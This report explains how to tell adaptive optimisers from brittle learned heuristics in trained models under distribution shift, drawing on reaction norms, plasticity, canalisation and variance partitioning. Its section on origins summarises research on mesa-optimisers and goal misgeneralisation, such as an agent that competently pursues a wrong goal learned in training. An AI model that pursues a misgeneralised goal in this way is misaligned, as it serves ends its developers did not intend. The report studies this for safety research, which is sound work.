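# Telling adaptive optimisers from brittle learned heuristics under distribution shift

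## The problem and the biological concepts used to study it

A machine-learning model can do well in training for two reasons. It may adjust its actions according to their results, and so adapt when conditions change. Or it may have learned fixed responses that happened to suit the training conditions. The difference appears only when conditions change, so it often does not show up in ordinary test scores. Biologists have long faced a similar problem with animals and plants, and researchers have begun to apply some of the biologists' concepts to trained models.

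Models that perform almost equally well on familiar kinds of data can behave differently on new kinds. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Half of the training strings were properly nested, such as `(()())`, and so had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other half had unequal numbers, so they could not nest. A model could get a perfect score by checking the nesting or by counting, and every model scored at least 99% on new strings of the same two kinds. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as `)(()`, which have equal numbers of each bracket but do not nest. One group of models mostly rejected these strings, as the nesting rule requires, while another accepted nearly all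 of them.

A smaller third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These models cannot have relied on that rule for the training strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the badly formed ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

The same thing happens with ordinary language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, asking, for example, whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding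 the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax and the others as using something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

### Adaptive optimisers and learned heuristics

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and the conditions it is later used in. The new conditions are called out-of-distribution. The bracket and sentence models only sort their inputs. The question matters more for models that act, because their actions have outcomes that may or may not guide their behaviour.

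In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest path between two intersections. Their route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours, whereas a driver who knew the city and wanted to reach the destination would have found another way. A map reconstructed from the models' outputs had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets.

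A cue is any observable signal that a response depends on, even if it no longer predicts what the environment requires. A learned heuristic is a rule that links cues to actions that worked in training, regardless of what those actions achieve now. An adaptive optimiser is a trained model that changes its actions with circumstances so that it still reaches some goal. The two differ in how they respond to changes in contingency, which is how much more likely an outcome is with an action than without it. If a contingency disappears while the cues stay the same, an adaptive optimiser changes its behaviour, while a learned heuristic continues as before.

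In this report, "adaptive optimiser" refers to the trained model and describes its behaviour, although engineers also use the phrase for training algorithms such as Adam, which adjusts the size of its steps as it updates a network's weights. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that work in a computer's command line, counting an agent as adapting if it revises its strategy after a change and still completes the original task, by whatever route.

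### Where the distinction comes from

In AI safety research the distinction goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which separates the purpose for which a system was produced from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces a neural network that does this, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and the training algorithm the base optimiser.

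Their definition concerns internal structure, and they say outright that a system's behaviour does not settle whether it meets the definition. "Adaptive optimiser" describes behaviour, so a system can meet one definition without meeting the other. A network with no internal search might store so many well-chosen responses that it reaches its goal under every change an experimenter tries. Another might search through plans using a false picture of the world, and fail. Experimenters can test whether a model is an adaptive optimiser without understanding its workings, but a pass covers only the changes they tried.

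Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy calculation of when training should favour search. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each requiring a policy of its own. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself each time it runs uses up f(x) of that budget. Training must spread the remainder over all N situations, while the network can devote its own x bits to the one it faces. Each situation therefore receives a total of

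(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. It follows that one more bit of run-time search is worth having as long as it costs training fewer than N bits. Varied environments thus favour search, and uniform ones favour stored heuristics. A few simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training on that game has no need to produce a search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes many questionable simplifications, and they expect a penalty on running time to push the other way, towards answers worked out in advance.

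A model that searches may still search for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red, then placed in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent goes efficiently to the red objects, it shows goal misgeneralisation: it is still competent in the new conditions, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In capability failure, the agent instead wanders and reaches nothing, having lost too much competence to pursue any goal effectively.

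Evolutionary psychologists made a related point about organisms nearly three decades earlier. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) objected to explaining a behaviour by showing that it raises an organism's fitness (roughly, its success in passing on its genes) under present conditions. Selection could only respond to past conditions, so an organism's present behaviour comes from mechanisms that those conditions shaped. The organism does well only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those mechanisms. This view is usually summarised by calling organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers.

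One of their examples is incest avoidance. Humans appear to judge who is a sibling partly by who shared their earliest years, which was a reliable cue among hunter-gatherers. Unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in one another. The mechanism worked as before, but growing up together no longer indicated kinship. The entry *adaptation executors* on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI alignment, gives the everyday example of people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients but do not start to find lettuce delicious.

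Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms use feedback to bring about a state that the brain represents, but that state is a more immediate goal than fitness, such as warmth. An animal can therefore pursue warmth flexibly while only executing an old adaptation with respect to fitness. Tooby and Cosmides wrote only about organisms, but the same reasoning applies to models, so whether a model is an adaptive optimiser depends on which goal is specified.

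### Reaction norms, plasticity and canalisation

Biologists use a reaction norm to describe how a genotype's trait varies with the environment. It is the function z = f_g(e), where g is the genotype, e the environment and z the trait. For AI, g is a trained model and z is its behaviour in environment e.

Richard Woltereck introduced the term "norm of reaction" in 1909, after experiments on the water flea *Daphnia*. He used lines that reproduce without mating, which let him observe one genotype under many conditions. *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* recounts that he plotted relative head height against nutrient level and found differently shaped curves for different strains. The effect of food thus depended on the strain, which biologists call gene–environment interaction. According to *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research*,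 some traits that responded to nutrients did not respond to temperature. Woltereck used "norm of reaction" for the whole set of curves, but since the 1920s biologists have used it for each single curve.

Plasticity is a change in a trait or behaviour in response to the environment while the genotype, or a model's weights, stays fixed. The standard example also comes from *Daphnia*, but involves its response to predators rather than food. Many of these animals grow helmets, spines or crests when they detect kairomones, chemicals that feeding predators release. *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala* notes that many species scale their defences to the concentration of the chemical. Defences take resources to produce, and *Ontogenetic Sequence of Differential Gene Expression in Predator‐Induced Daphnia pulex* adds that the animals save those resources when predators are absent.

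The helmet is a plastic trait and usually useful, but *Daphnia* grows it in response to a chemical cue, without checking whether it reduces the chance of being eaten. If an experimenter put the chemical into a tank without predators, the animal would spend resources on a helmet it did not need. By the definitions above, that makes the response closer to a learned heuristic than to adaptive optimisation, even though it varies with the environment. Similarly, a model that behaves differently in different settings may simply have a different stored response for each.

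Canalisation, the opposite of plasticity, is the insensitivity of a trait or behaviour to variation in the environment, in the genes or, for models, in inputs and training details. When a reaction norm is plotted against an environmental variable, a flat line shows canalisation against that variable and a slope shows plasticity. *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* treats the two as aspects of one evolved response, and adds that the response is adaptive only within a certain range of environments. Far outside the conditions a species has experienced, there is no reason to expect either plasticity or canalisation to be useful.

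In *Cognitive plasticity*, the biologist Marty says that plasticity can be harmful as well as helpful, and that reaction norms suit some traits better than others. They work well for traits that respond in a settled way to a given environment. They work less well for the immune system, because a first infection improves the body's defences against a second, and a single curve does not capture that improvement. A language model that gets better at a task over a long conversation would present the same problem, since its response depends on what came earlier in the conversation as well as on the current input.

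### Two ways to apply the biology to models

To apply these concepts to a trained model, we have to decide what counts as its genotype and its environment. There are two reasonable choices.

| | Fixed-weights mapping | Training-recipe mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights of the finished model | Architecture and training recipe |
| Environment | Inputs and surroundings when the model runs | Training history: data, their order, random starting values |
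| Phenotype | Behaviour in a given setting | The finished model |
| Question it answers | How will this model behave if conditions change? | Would another training run have produced the same behaviour? |

*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares in-context learning to plasticity and in-weight learning to genetic evolution. A transformer's output depends on its weights and its prompt, much as the form of a *Daphnia* depends on its genotype and a chemical cue. With in-context learning, a model adjusts its outputs to information in the prompt while its weights stay the same. With in-weight learning, training stores information in the weights, and the model uses it whatever the prompt says. *Model Medicine* (2026) draws a similar parallel with gene–environment interaction, because behaviour varies with the instructions given to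 one set of weights and also between models given the same instructions.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) also treats plasticity in this sense mathematically. It uses a generalised form of directed information to measure how much an agent's observations influence its actions. The original form sums, over time steps, the information one sequence gives about the next item in a second sequence beyond what the second's past already gives. An agent whose observations cannot affect its actions has no plasticity. The measure does not account for whether the influence is beneficial, so a model that reacts strongly to a misleading cue can score high.

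The fixed-weights mapping allows cleaner experiments than Woltereck could run, because a researcher can place identical weights in any number of environments and restart them from the same state each time.

The training-recipe mapping is an inference from the biology, not a proposal by Ku and colleagues. The bracket experiment fits it well, though Li and colleagues describe their results in other terms. The recipe includes a network's depth and its weight decay (a penalty on large weights), while the history includes the starting values and the order of the examples. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, which is a canalised result. Two- and three-layer networks could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the settings and the random seed. The BERT copies shared a recipe and differed only in chance details of training. Their scores on the usual test were strongly canalised,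 with a spread of 1.2 percentage points, but their handling of swapped sentences was not.

Some researchers build systems that separate the genome from the network. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), a compact genome directs the growth of a network, and a separate rule then adjusts the network's connections during its lifetime. The grown networks had an 8.4-fold competence advantage over randomly wired ones, and their layout mattered more to performance than the lifetime adjustments.

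This separation underlies an objection to the fixed-weights mapping. Critics of comparisons between evolution and AI training point out that a genome mostly sets up a brain's learning rules and sources of reward, and the person then acquires behaviour over years of experience. Weights specify behaviour much more directly, so a trained model resembles a developed organism more than a genome. Hubinger and colleagues also noted in 2019 that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas deep learning selects the weights themselves.

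The objection is strongest against examples like the kibbutz, where children grew up in the new environment rather than entering it as adults with fully formed habits. This resembles running an old training recipe on new data more than deploying a finished model. The behaviour of modern humans is therefore weak evidence about how fixed weights will respond to distribution shift.

Defenders of the comparison reply that the ambiguity of the evidence matters more than how a system stores its behaviour. If many rules fit the original conditions equally well and most of them fail elsewhere, a selection process will probably settle on one that fails, unless some bias favours the better ones. The bracket and BERT results support the premise that several rules can fit equally well, but they support the conclusion less strongly, because the outcome in both experiments varied between runs.

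The objection does not undermine the experimental method, because researchers can hold a system constant, vary its conditions and plot its response whether or not weights resemble DNA. Ku and colleagues limit their analogy to function and do not claim that transformers and organisms share a mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues call theirs "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, since humans show that a selection process can produce an optimiser with goals of its own. Experiments on models are needed to establish how often trained models go wrong in this way.

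"Plasticity" has another established meaning in machine learning. Continual learning research trains networks on one task after another and studies "loss of plasticity", a network's declining ability to learn from further training. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) connects that field with evolutionary biology, but loss of plasticity concerns changes to the weights, while the biological sense, applied to a finished model, concerns changes in behaviour under fixed weights. A network that no longer learns from new training may still respond very differently to different prompts.

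## How to measure a reaction norm, in organisms and in models

The simplest reaction norm is a straight line:

P = a + bC

Here P is the trait or behaviour and C is the cue. The intercept a is the value of P when C is zero, and the slope b is the change in P for each extra unit of C. If a *Daphnia* grew a helmet 10 units long in clean water, and 5 units longer for each unit of kairomone, a would be 10 and b would be 5.

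The intercept's meaning depends on where the cue's scale begins. Zero degrees Celsius may be a temperature the animals never meet. Researchers therefore often subtract the average cue value first, so that the intercept describes behaviour in typical conditions. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) does this for robots, whose activity level might equal a baseline plus a slope times the difference between battery voltage and expected voltage. Hunt points out that the straight line is only a local approximation and that a slope of zero can be a sensible design. A robot gains little by responding to a cue that predicts conditions poorly, or to changes that come faster than it can react. A slope of zero is a fault only if the best action changes with the cue.

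### Many individuals, each with its own line

Behavioural ecologists long studied two things separately: an animal's average level of behaviour across contexts, which they call personality, and its responsiveness to the environment. Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioural reaction norms*, treated them as complementary aspects of the individual and put both into one framework. Each animal gets its own line, and the average level is the line's height while the responsiveness is its slope. In symbols,

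P_ij = (a + a_i) + (b + b_i)C_ij + e_ij

where i labels the animal and j the observation. The population has an average intercept a and an average slope b. Animal i departs from them by a_i and b_i, and e_ij is whatever remains on that occasion. Statisticians call this a random-slope model, because it treats the departures as draws from a distribution and estimates how spread out that distribution is.

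V_a is the variance of the intercepts, V_b is the variance of the slopes, and V_e is the residual variance. The covariance Cov_ab measures whether animals with high intercepts also tend to have steep slopes. A fuller version of the model gives each animal its own residual variance, since some are more erratic than others even when their average responses are the same.

The model also gives the amount by which individuals differ at any particular cue value:

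V_a + 2C·Cov_ab + C²·V_b

Suppose V_a is 4, V_b is 1 and the covariance is zero. The variance between individuals is then 4 at C = 0 and 20 at C = 4. Individuals that are similar in one environment can therefore differ widely in another, as the 100 copies of BERT did when the test changed.

Repeated measurement separates these quantities. If two animals are each measured twice at C = 1, one might score 18 and 22 and the other 28 and 32. The scatter within each pair comes from residual variance. The gap between the averages of 20 and 30 is mostly a difference between the animals, but an average of n measurements still contains chance variation of V_e/n, which the analysis has to subtract. If both animals then average 30 at C = 2, the first has a slope of 10 and the second a slope of zero. With only one measurement per animal at each level, nobody could tell a real difference in slope from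 chance.

De Villemereuil and Chevin (2025), in *Partitioning the phenotypic and genetic variances of reaction norms*, divide the total variance in a trait into parts that apply to norms of any shape. Leaving aside a finer division of the genetic part, which matters mainly for breeding and evolution, the result is

V_P = V_Plas + V_G + V_G×E + V_Res

The last column below carries their scheme over to models and is an inference from it.

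| Component | In organisms | In a set of trained models |
|---|---|---|
| V_Plas | Change in the average trait from one environment to another | Change in the models' average behaviour as the cue changes |
| V_G | Differences between genotypes in their average level | Differences between models in their average level |
| V_G×E | Differences between genotypes in how they respond | Differences between models in how they respond |
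| V_Res | Unmeasured conditions, developmental noise, measurement error | Random sampling of outputs, uncontrolled details of the prompt, scoring errors |

When reaction norms are straight lines and the cue is centred, V_Plas equals b²·V(C), V_G equals V_a, and V_G×E equals V_b·V(C), where V(C) is the variance of the cue values tested. An experimenter who tests the same organisms over a wider range of cue values will therefore report a larger share of the variance for plasticity and interaction.

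The interaction can be the largest source of differences between genotypes. In one of de Villemereuil and Chevin's simulations, with 20 genotypes in 10 environments, genetic differences made up 30% of the total variance, and 21 of those 30 percentage points came from differences in response. Comparing only the genotypes' averages would have missed 70% of the genetic variation.

### Curves and delays

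Many reaction norms are curved, as when performance peaks at a middling temperature or a trait rises and then levels off. One way to handle this is to add a squared term, so that P = a + bC + dC², and split V_Plas into the parts due to slope and curvature. This split depends even more on the choice of environments than the totals do. De Villemereuil and Chevin give an example of a reaction norm for which slope accounts for 33% of the plastic variance if the environments follow a bell curve, and 56% if they are spread evenly over a range with the same mean and variance.

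A quadratic can also be the wrong shape for a reaction norm. When an experimenter uses a few fixed levels, it is safer to treat them as separate categories, estimate the average at each, and calculate the plastic variance, V_Plas, from those averages without assuming any curve. The experimenter can then judge a fitted curve by how much of that variance it reproduces. A quadratic captured 89% of the plastic variance for a simulated S-shaped norm, all of it through the straight-line term, but only 65% for a lopsided temperature-performance curve.

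Even a well-chosen curve describes behaviour at one moment. Dupont, Thierry and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond reaction norms*, argue that biologists have neglected the speed of plastic responses. An organism may ignore a change until the change passes some threshold, take time to begin responding, and then move towards its new state at some rate. Its capacity for plasticity is how far it eventually moves, so an experimenter who measures too early will underestimate that capacity.

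In one experiment, researchers took genetically identical cells of *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled organism, kept at 23°C, exposed them to five temperatures between 19°C and 35°C, and tracked how fast they swam. The reaction norm was flat at the moment of transfer, a sloping straight line after 15 minutes, logarithmic after 30 minutes, and S-shaped from two hours onwards. The cells adjusted faster at some temperatures than at others, so the shape of the norm changed as well as its height. Other responses are temporary. For example, cells make heat-shock proteins after a rise in temperature and then cut back even if the heat continues, so a late measurement would miss the response.

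Plasticity is also less useful if conditions fluctuate faster than an organism can respond, because the organism then spends much of its time adjusted to past conditions.

Dupont and colleagues' point also applies to any model that receives feedback while it works, though they discuss only organisms. For a model, time since the change can be counted in steps, conversational turns or examples seen. An agent that repeats a failed action twice and then switches has one reaction norm on its first attempt and another on its third. Dupont and colleagues advise sampling at least twice as fast as the response being measured, so the experimenter should record every turn for an agent that adapts within a few turns.

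### A protocol for trained models

The procedure below adapts the biological design to machine learning. It is inferred from the works above, none of which describes it for models trained from different random seeds.

1. Choose an environmental axis and several levels along it, some inside the training range and some outside. The best action should depend on this axis, or a suspected heuristic should. Hold everything else constant.
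2. Choose a behaviour, and record it on a scale with room at both ends. Decide whether to record actions or outcomes, since a model may need to vary its actions to keep an outcome stable.
3. Train several models with the same recipe and different seeds, and treat each as an individual. To compare recipes, train several models with each.
4. Run every model repeatedly at every level, restarting it from the same state each time. Where the model gets feedback, record its behaviour at successive steps after the change.
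5. Plot each model's averages before fitting anything. If the plots look straight, fit the random-slope model. If they bend, treat the levels as categories.
6. Report the average norm, the variance of the intercepts and slopes, their covariance and the residual variance, with the uncertainty of each. Give the range of the cue and show the individual curves.

In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the random-slope model takes one line of code: `behaviour ~ cue + (1 + cue | model)`. The part outside the brackets specifies the average intercept and slope, and the part inside allows each model its own intercept and slope.

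Step 4 requires some randomness in the outputs. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose words, and at zero they give nearly the same answer every time. In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) set the temperature to zero to measure what he calls Reactivity in 10 small language models. Reactivity is how much the output changes when only the scenario around a question changes, for example from a hospital to a boardroom. Using zero keeps random variation out of the score but leaves no estimate of V_Res, so the changes can't be compared with the model's ordinary variability. Reactivity also measures the size of a change but not its direction, so two models that move in opposite directions can get the same score.

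Training several models is the most expensive step, but extra runs of one model are a poor substitute, as a simulation in Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows. Kishore generated artificial data in which three language models scored 120 pieces of writing, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of a single combination agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93. But as a measure of what any suitable model and wording would give, a single score had a reliability of 0.74. Five runs raised this only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

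Repeating a run averages out only run-to-run noise, so a thousand samples from one seed reveal a lot about that seed's reaction norm but almost nothing about another seed's. Similarly, in De Villemereuil and Chevin's simulations with fixed environmental levels, precision depended more on the number of genotypes than on the number of environments.

Testing only a few models gives a poor estimate of how much models vary. With three models, Kishore estimated the variance in their overall severity at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that more sampling cannot average away the effects of deliberate choices such as the temperature or the scoring method. The experimenter has to try alternatives and report how much the result changes.

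Nobody is likely to train a frontier language model ten times just to estimate variance. Researchers can still measure the reaction norm of one finished model, or compare finished models from different developers. In such a comparison, V_G and V_G×E mix differences in recipe with differences due to chance, so researchers cannot tell from them whether another run of the same recipe would have behaved the same way.

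### Three models that agree in training

Suppose a model orders sandwiches for a café. On an ordinary day 10 customers want one, and each coach party that has booked brings 10 more. If C is the number of coach parties, the best order is 10 + 10C. During training there were never more than two coaches in a day. Three trained models then place these orders:

| Coach parties (C) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
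|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model C | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Testing only on days with one coach party can't distinguish the three models, because they all order 20 sandwiches. Testing across the whole training range, from C = 0 to C = 2, distinguishes model B, which always orders 20. Models A and C place the same orders throughout that range, so repeating those tests can't distinguish them. A test at C = 3 can, because model A orders 40 and model C orders 30.

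The variance partition changes in the same way. Over the training range, each of the three models orders 20 sandwiches on average, so V_G is zero. Two-thirds of the variance is V_Plas and one-third is V_G×E, which comes entirely from model B's failure to respond. Over the full range from 0 to 4, V_Plas falls to 49% of the variance, V_G rises to 16% and V_G×E is 35%. There is no residual because the example has no noise. Since the models are the same in both calculations, a report of "35% interaction" means little unless it also gives the range.

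Averaging across models can also mislead. Over the training range, the mean order across the three models rises from 13.3 to 26.7, a slope of 6.7 per coach party, but two of the models have a slope of 10 and the third has a slope of zero. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, routinely train agents from many seeds and then report the best one or the average, which conceals the range of behaviour that training produced.

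Opposite slopes can cancel out in an average. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual language models, examined how performance varies with the number of pieces into which a model's tokenizer splits each word. On reasoning tests, the average effect was hard to distinguish from zero, yet differences between the models' individual slopes accounted for 12.1% of the variance. The average alone would have suggested that word-splitting hardly mattered.

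Fitting a straight line to model C's five orders is similarly misleading. The line has a slope of 5 and captures 78% of the variance, but it predicts 34 sandwiches at C = 4 and keeps rising, whereas the model's orders levelled off at 30. Treating the levels as categories preserves the plateau.

A plateau may also come from the measuring instrument. If the café's order form accepted no more than 30 sandwiches, the recorded order for model A would be 30 at C = 2, 3 and 4, the same as for model C. Scores can also flatten at the bottom of a scale. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether language models could plan actions that would give other people particular beliefs, in settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception. Two of the weakest models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the steadiest pass rates across settings, as steady overall as those of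 humans. The paper attributes this to a floor effect, because the pass rate of a model that nearly always fails has little room to vary.

Finally, the experimenter may vary the wrong thing. If the café's tests changed the wording of the booking messages and kept C at 1, all three models would look perfectly canalised. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. Earlier studies had found that language models' preferences stayed stable when researchers paraphrased the questions or reordered the options. Trhlik and colleagues instead changed the task, asking models to choose between countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choices varied far more with the task than with paraphrasing or temperature, so the earlier finding of stability, though correct for the changes those studies tested,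 did not extend to changes of task.

Model A passes every test in the table, but the results don't show why. It may order 40 sandwiches because 40 will sell, or because it has learned to add 10 for each booking. The two explanations predict different orders only if the relationship between bookings and sales changes, for instance because coach parties start bringing their own lunch.

### How the variance divides in language models

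Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have divided language-model behaviour into components of this kind. They compare different finished models, not models trained with the same recipe from different random seeds.

The cleanest design is in *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), where 10 openly available models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how emotionally arousing a word is. Each model repeated its ratings five times, for a total of about 74.9 million. These repetitions allowed Kriegmair and Wulff to separate four components of variation. If the words are treated as environments, the effect shared by all models corresponds to V_Plas, each model's general tendency to rate high or low to V_G, the interaction between model and word to V_G×E, and noise to V_Res.

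On average, the shared effect accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the interaction for 16.9%. The interaction ranged from 4.8%, for how pleasant a word is, to 34.0%, for how strongly it suggests one gender. In simulated data without an interaction, the same analysis never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to one, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A model's peculiarities on one scale were easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models. This is good evidence that models have stable responses of their own to particular inputs. However, rating single words is very different from acting, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behaviour elsewhere.

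On tests of ability, *DEPART* found that the main source of variance in scores depended on the kind of test. On language-understanding tests, the identity of the model explained 66.7% of the variance, so a model that was strong on one test tended to be strong on others. On reasoning tests, the interaction between model and test explained 46.3%, more than the differences between the models' overall levels. A single average score would be a fair summary of a model's language understanding but a poor summary of its reasoning.

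*ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found large interactions between models and tests, and between models and individual questions. Differences between whole repeated runs explained only 0.6% of the variance among models. Random variation on single questions would fall into the remainder, which was 26.7%, so the 0.6% figure doesn't show that models are almost deterministic.

Even for the same set of models, the share of variation due to model identity depends on the behaviour. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), it was 4% for ratings of how related words are, 36% for one kind of false memory and 49% for accuracy in recognising earlier material. The study had only six models and describes its estimates as indicative. Still, the spread is wide enough that a general figure for how much behaviour depends on the model seems unhelpful.

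For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered the largest collection of records of agents at work, 345,667 in total. They analysed a sample covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). They estimated and removed the average effect of each task and harness, and gave each model its own intercept. Of 318 behavioural features, such as how often an agent plans, 79 passed tests of whether they were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

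The statistical model used by Zhao and colleagues gives each AI model its own intercept but not its own slope, so if one model plans more only when writing software, that difference goes into the residual. Requiring features to be consistent across tasks then tends to discard those with the largest differences of this kind. The threshold for differing between models was also low, since a feature could pass if model identity explained 10% of its remaining variance. The study shows that agents have recognisable average habits, but it mostly does not measure how much those habits change from one task to another.

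Trhlik and colleagues come closer to measuring responsiveness, although they counted significant changes instead of partitioning variance. For each of five models, they made 60 comparisons between pairs of writing tasks. The ranking of countries changed significantly in 15 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five models favoured countries of the Global South more than usual when writing a video script, and those of the Global North more than usual when given no task. In the terms used above, the models shared an average norm but differed in how far they moved along it.

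A model can respond strongly to a change in context without responding appropriately. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) models human behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise. It cites a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variation in 26 traits was within individuals, across occasions. Language models instructed to play such people did not reproduce these changes across contexts. Their choices may well shift between a news article and a video script, as Trhlik and colleagues found, without shifting as a particular person's would.

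## Canalised behaviour: fixed actions, stable outcomes and hidden variation

The slope of a reaction norm depends on what is measured, so a flat norm is not safe evidence of a learned heuristic, nor a steep one of an adaptive optimiser. A driver who changes route each day to avoid traffic but always arrives at nine has a steep norm for route and a flat one for arrival time. An observer who recorded only the route would call the driver flexible, while one who recorded only the arrival time would call the same driver rigid.

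### Waddington's concept and how to measure it

The concept of canalisation, which the British biologist Conrad Waddington developed in the early 1940s, was about stable outcomes from the beginning. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he wrote that natural selection tends to channel development so that roughly normal organs form even when the genes or the surroundings are slightly abnormal. Polikoff, in *C. H. Waddington and modern evolutionary theory*, describes a buffer that protects development from environmental disruption as it proceeds towards a fairly definite end state, such as a complete organ.

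Schlichting and Smith (2002), in *Phenotypic plasticity*, distinguish buffering against mutations from buffering against variation in the environment. To measure environmental canalisation, a biologist can raise one genotype in several environments and calculate the variance of the trait. To measure genetic canalisation, the biologist keeps the environment constant and compares genotypes. In both cases low variance means little without a comparison, because a disturbance may simply be too weak to affect anything. One simple index is

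1 − V_t / V_r

where V_t is the variance of the tested trait under the disturbance and V_r is the variance of a reference that received the same disturbance. If the reference has a variance of 50 and the tested trait a variance of 5, the index is 0.9. To apply this to trained models, which is an inference from the biology, a researcher would vary the inputs to one set of weights for the environmental version, and compare models trained from different seeds for the genetic one.

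Schlichting and Smith point out that changeable environments can favour canalisation as well as plasticity, for the same reasons that a slope of zero can be sensible in a robot. A flat reaction norm is therefore not evidence that a species evolved in uniform conditions.

### Stable actions and stable outcomes

The café models from the previous section show how much depends on what the experimenter records. The action is the number of sandwiches ordered, and the outcome is the surplus or shortfall at the end of the day. Across the full range of zero to four coach parties, the variances are:

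| | Variance of the order | Variance of the surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (always orders the right number) | 200 | 0 |
| Model B (always orders 20) | 0 | 200 |
| Model C (never orders more than 30) | 64 | 64 |

Demand has a variance of 200. Model A absorbs all of it by changing the order, whereas model B passes all of it on to the café. Model B is therefore the most canalised of the three models when judged by orders alone, but model A is the most canalised when judged by results.

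The kelp *Nereocystis* resembles model A. It survives only if waves do not tear it loose. Schlichting and Smith describe how its blade shape, blade ruffling and stalk thickness vary with local waves and currents, which keeps the force per unit of cross-section much the same in rough and calm water. They expect selection to hold fitness steady, which may require large changes in the traits that contribute to it. Training might similarly hold reward steady across the training conditions while actions vary, though this is an inference from their argument.

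Actions and outcomes can each be stable or variable, which gives four combinations:

| | Stable outcome | Varying outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Varying action** | A thermostat turns the heating on and off, and the room stays near 20°C | A steering device overcorrects and keeps swinging past its target |
| **Fixed action** | A bottle cap keeps the water in, whichever way up the bottle is | A sprinkler runs for ten minutes every morning, in drought or rain |

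The sprinkler shows the pattern most people expect of a heuristic, and experiments on plants have produced the same pattern deliberately. Many plants grow taller when light reflected from leaves indicates that neighbours are close. Researchers have trouble showing that this response is useful, because a normal plant rarely takes the wrong form for its surroundings and they can't see how badly it would do if it did. They therefore studied plants whose light sensing they had disrupted. Schlichting and Smith report that mutants that grew tall even in the open did badly there, and that genetically modified plants that always stayed short did badly in crowds. An equivalent test for a model would be to force it to repeat one action in every condition and measure how much worse it does.

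The bottle cap's combination is not evidence for or against adaptation. If one action is best in every condition tested, an adaptive optimiser and a heuristic will both repeat it. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to find a condition in which that action stops working.

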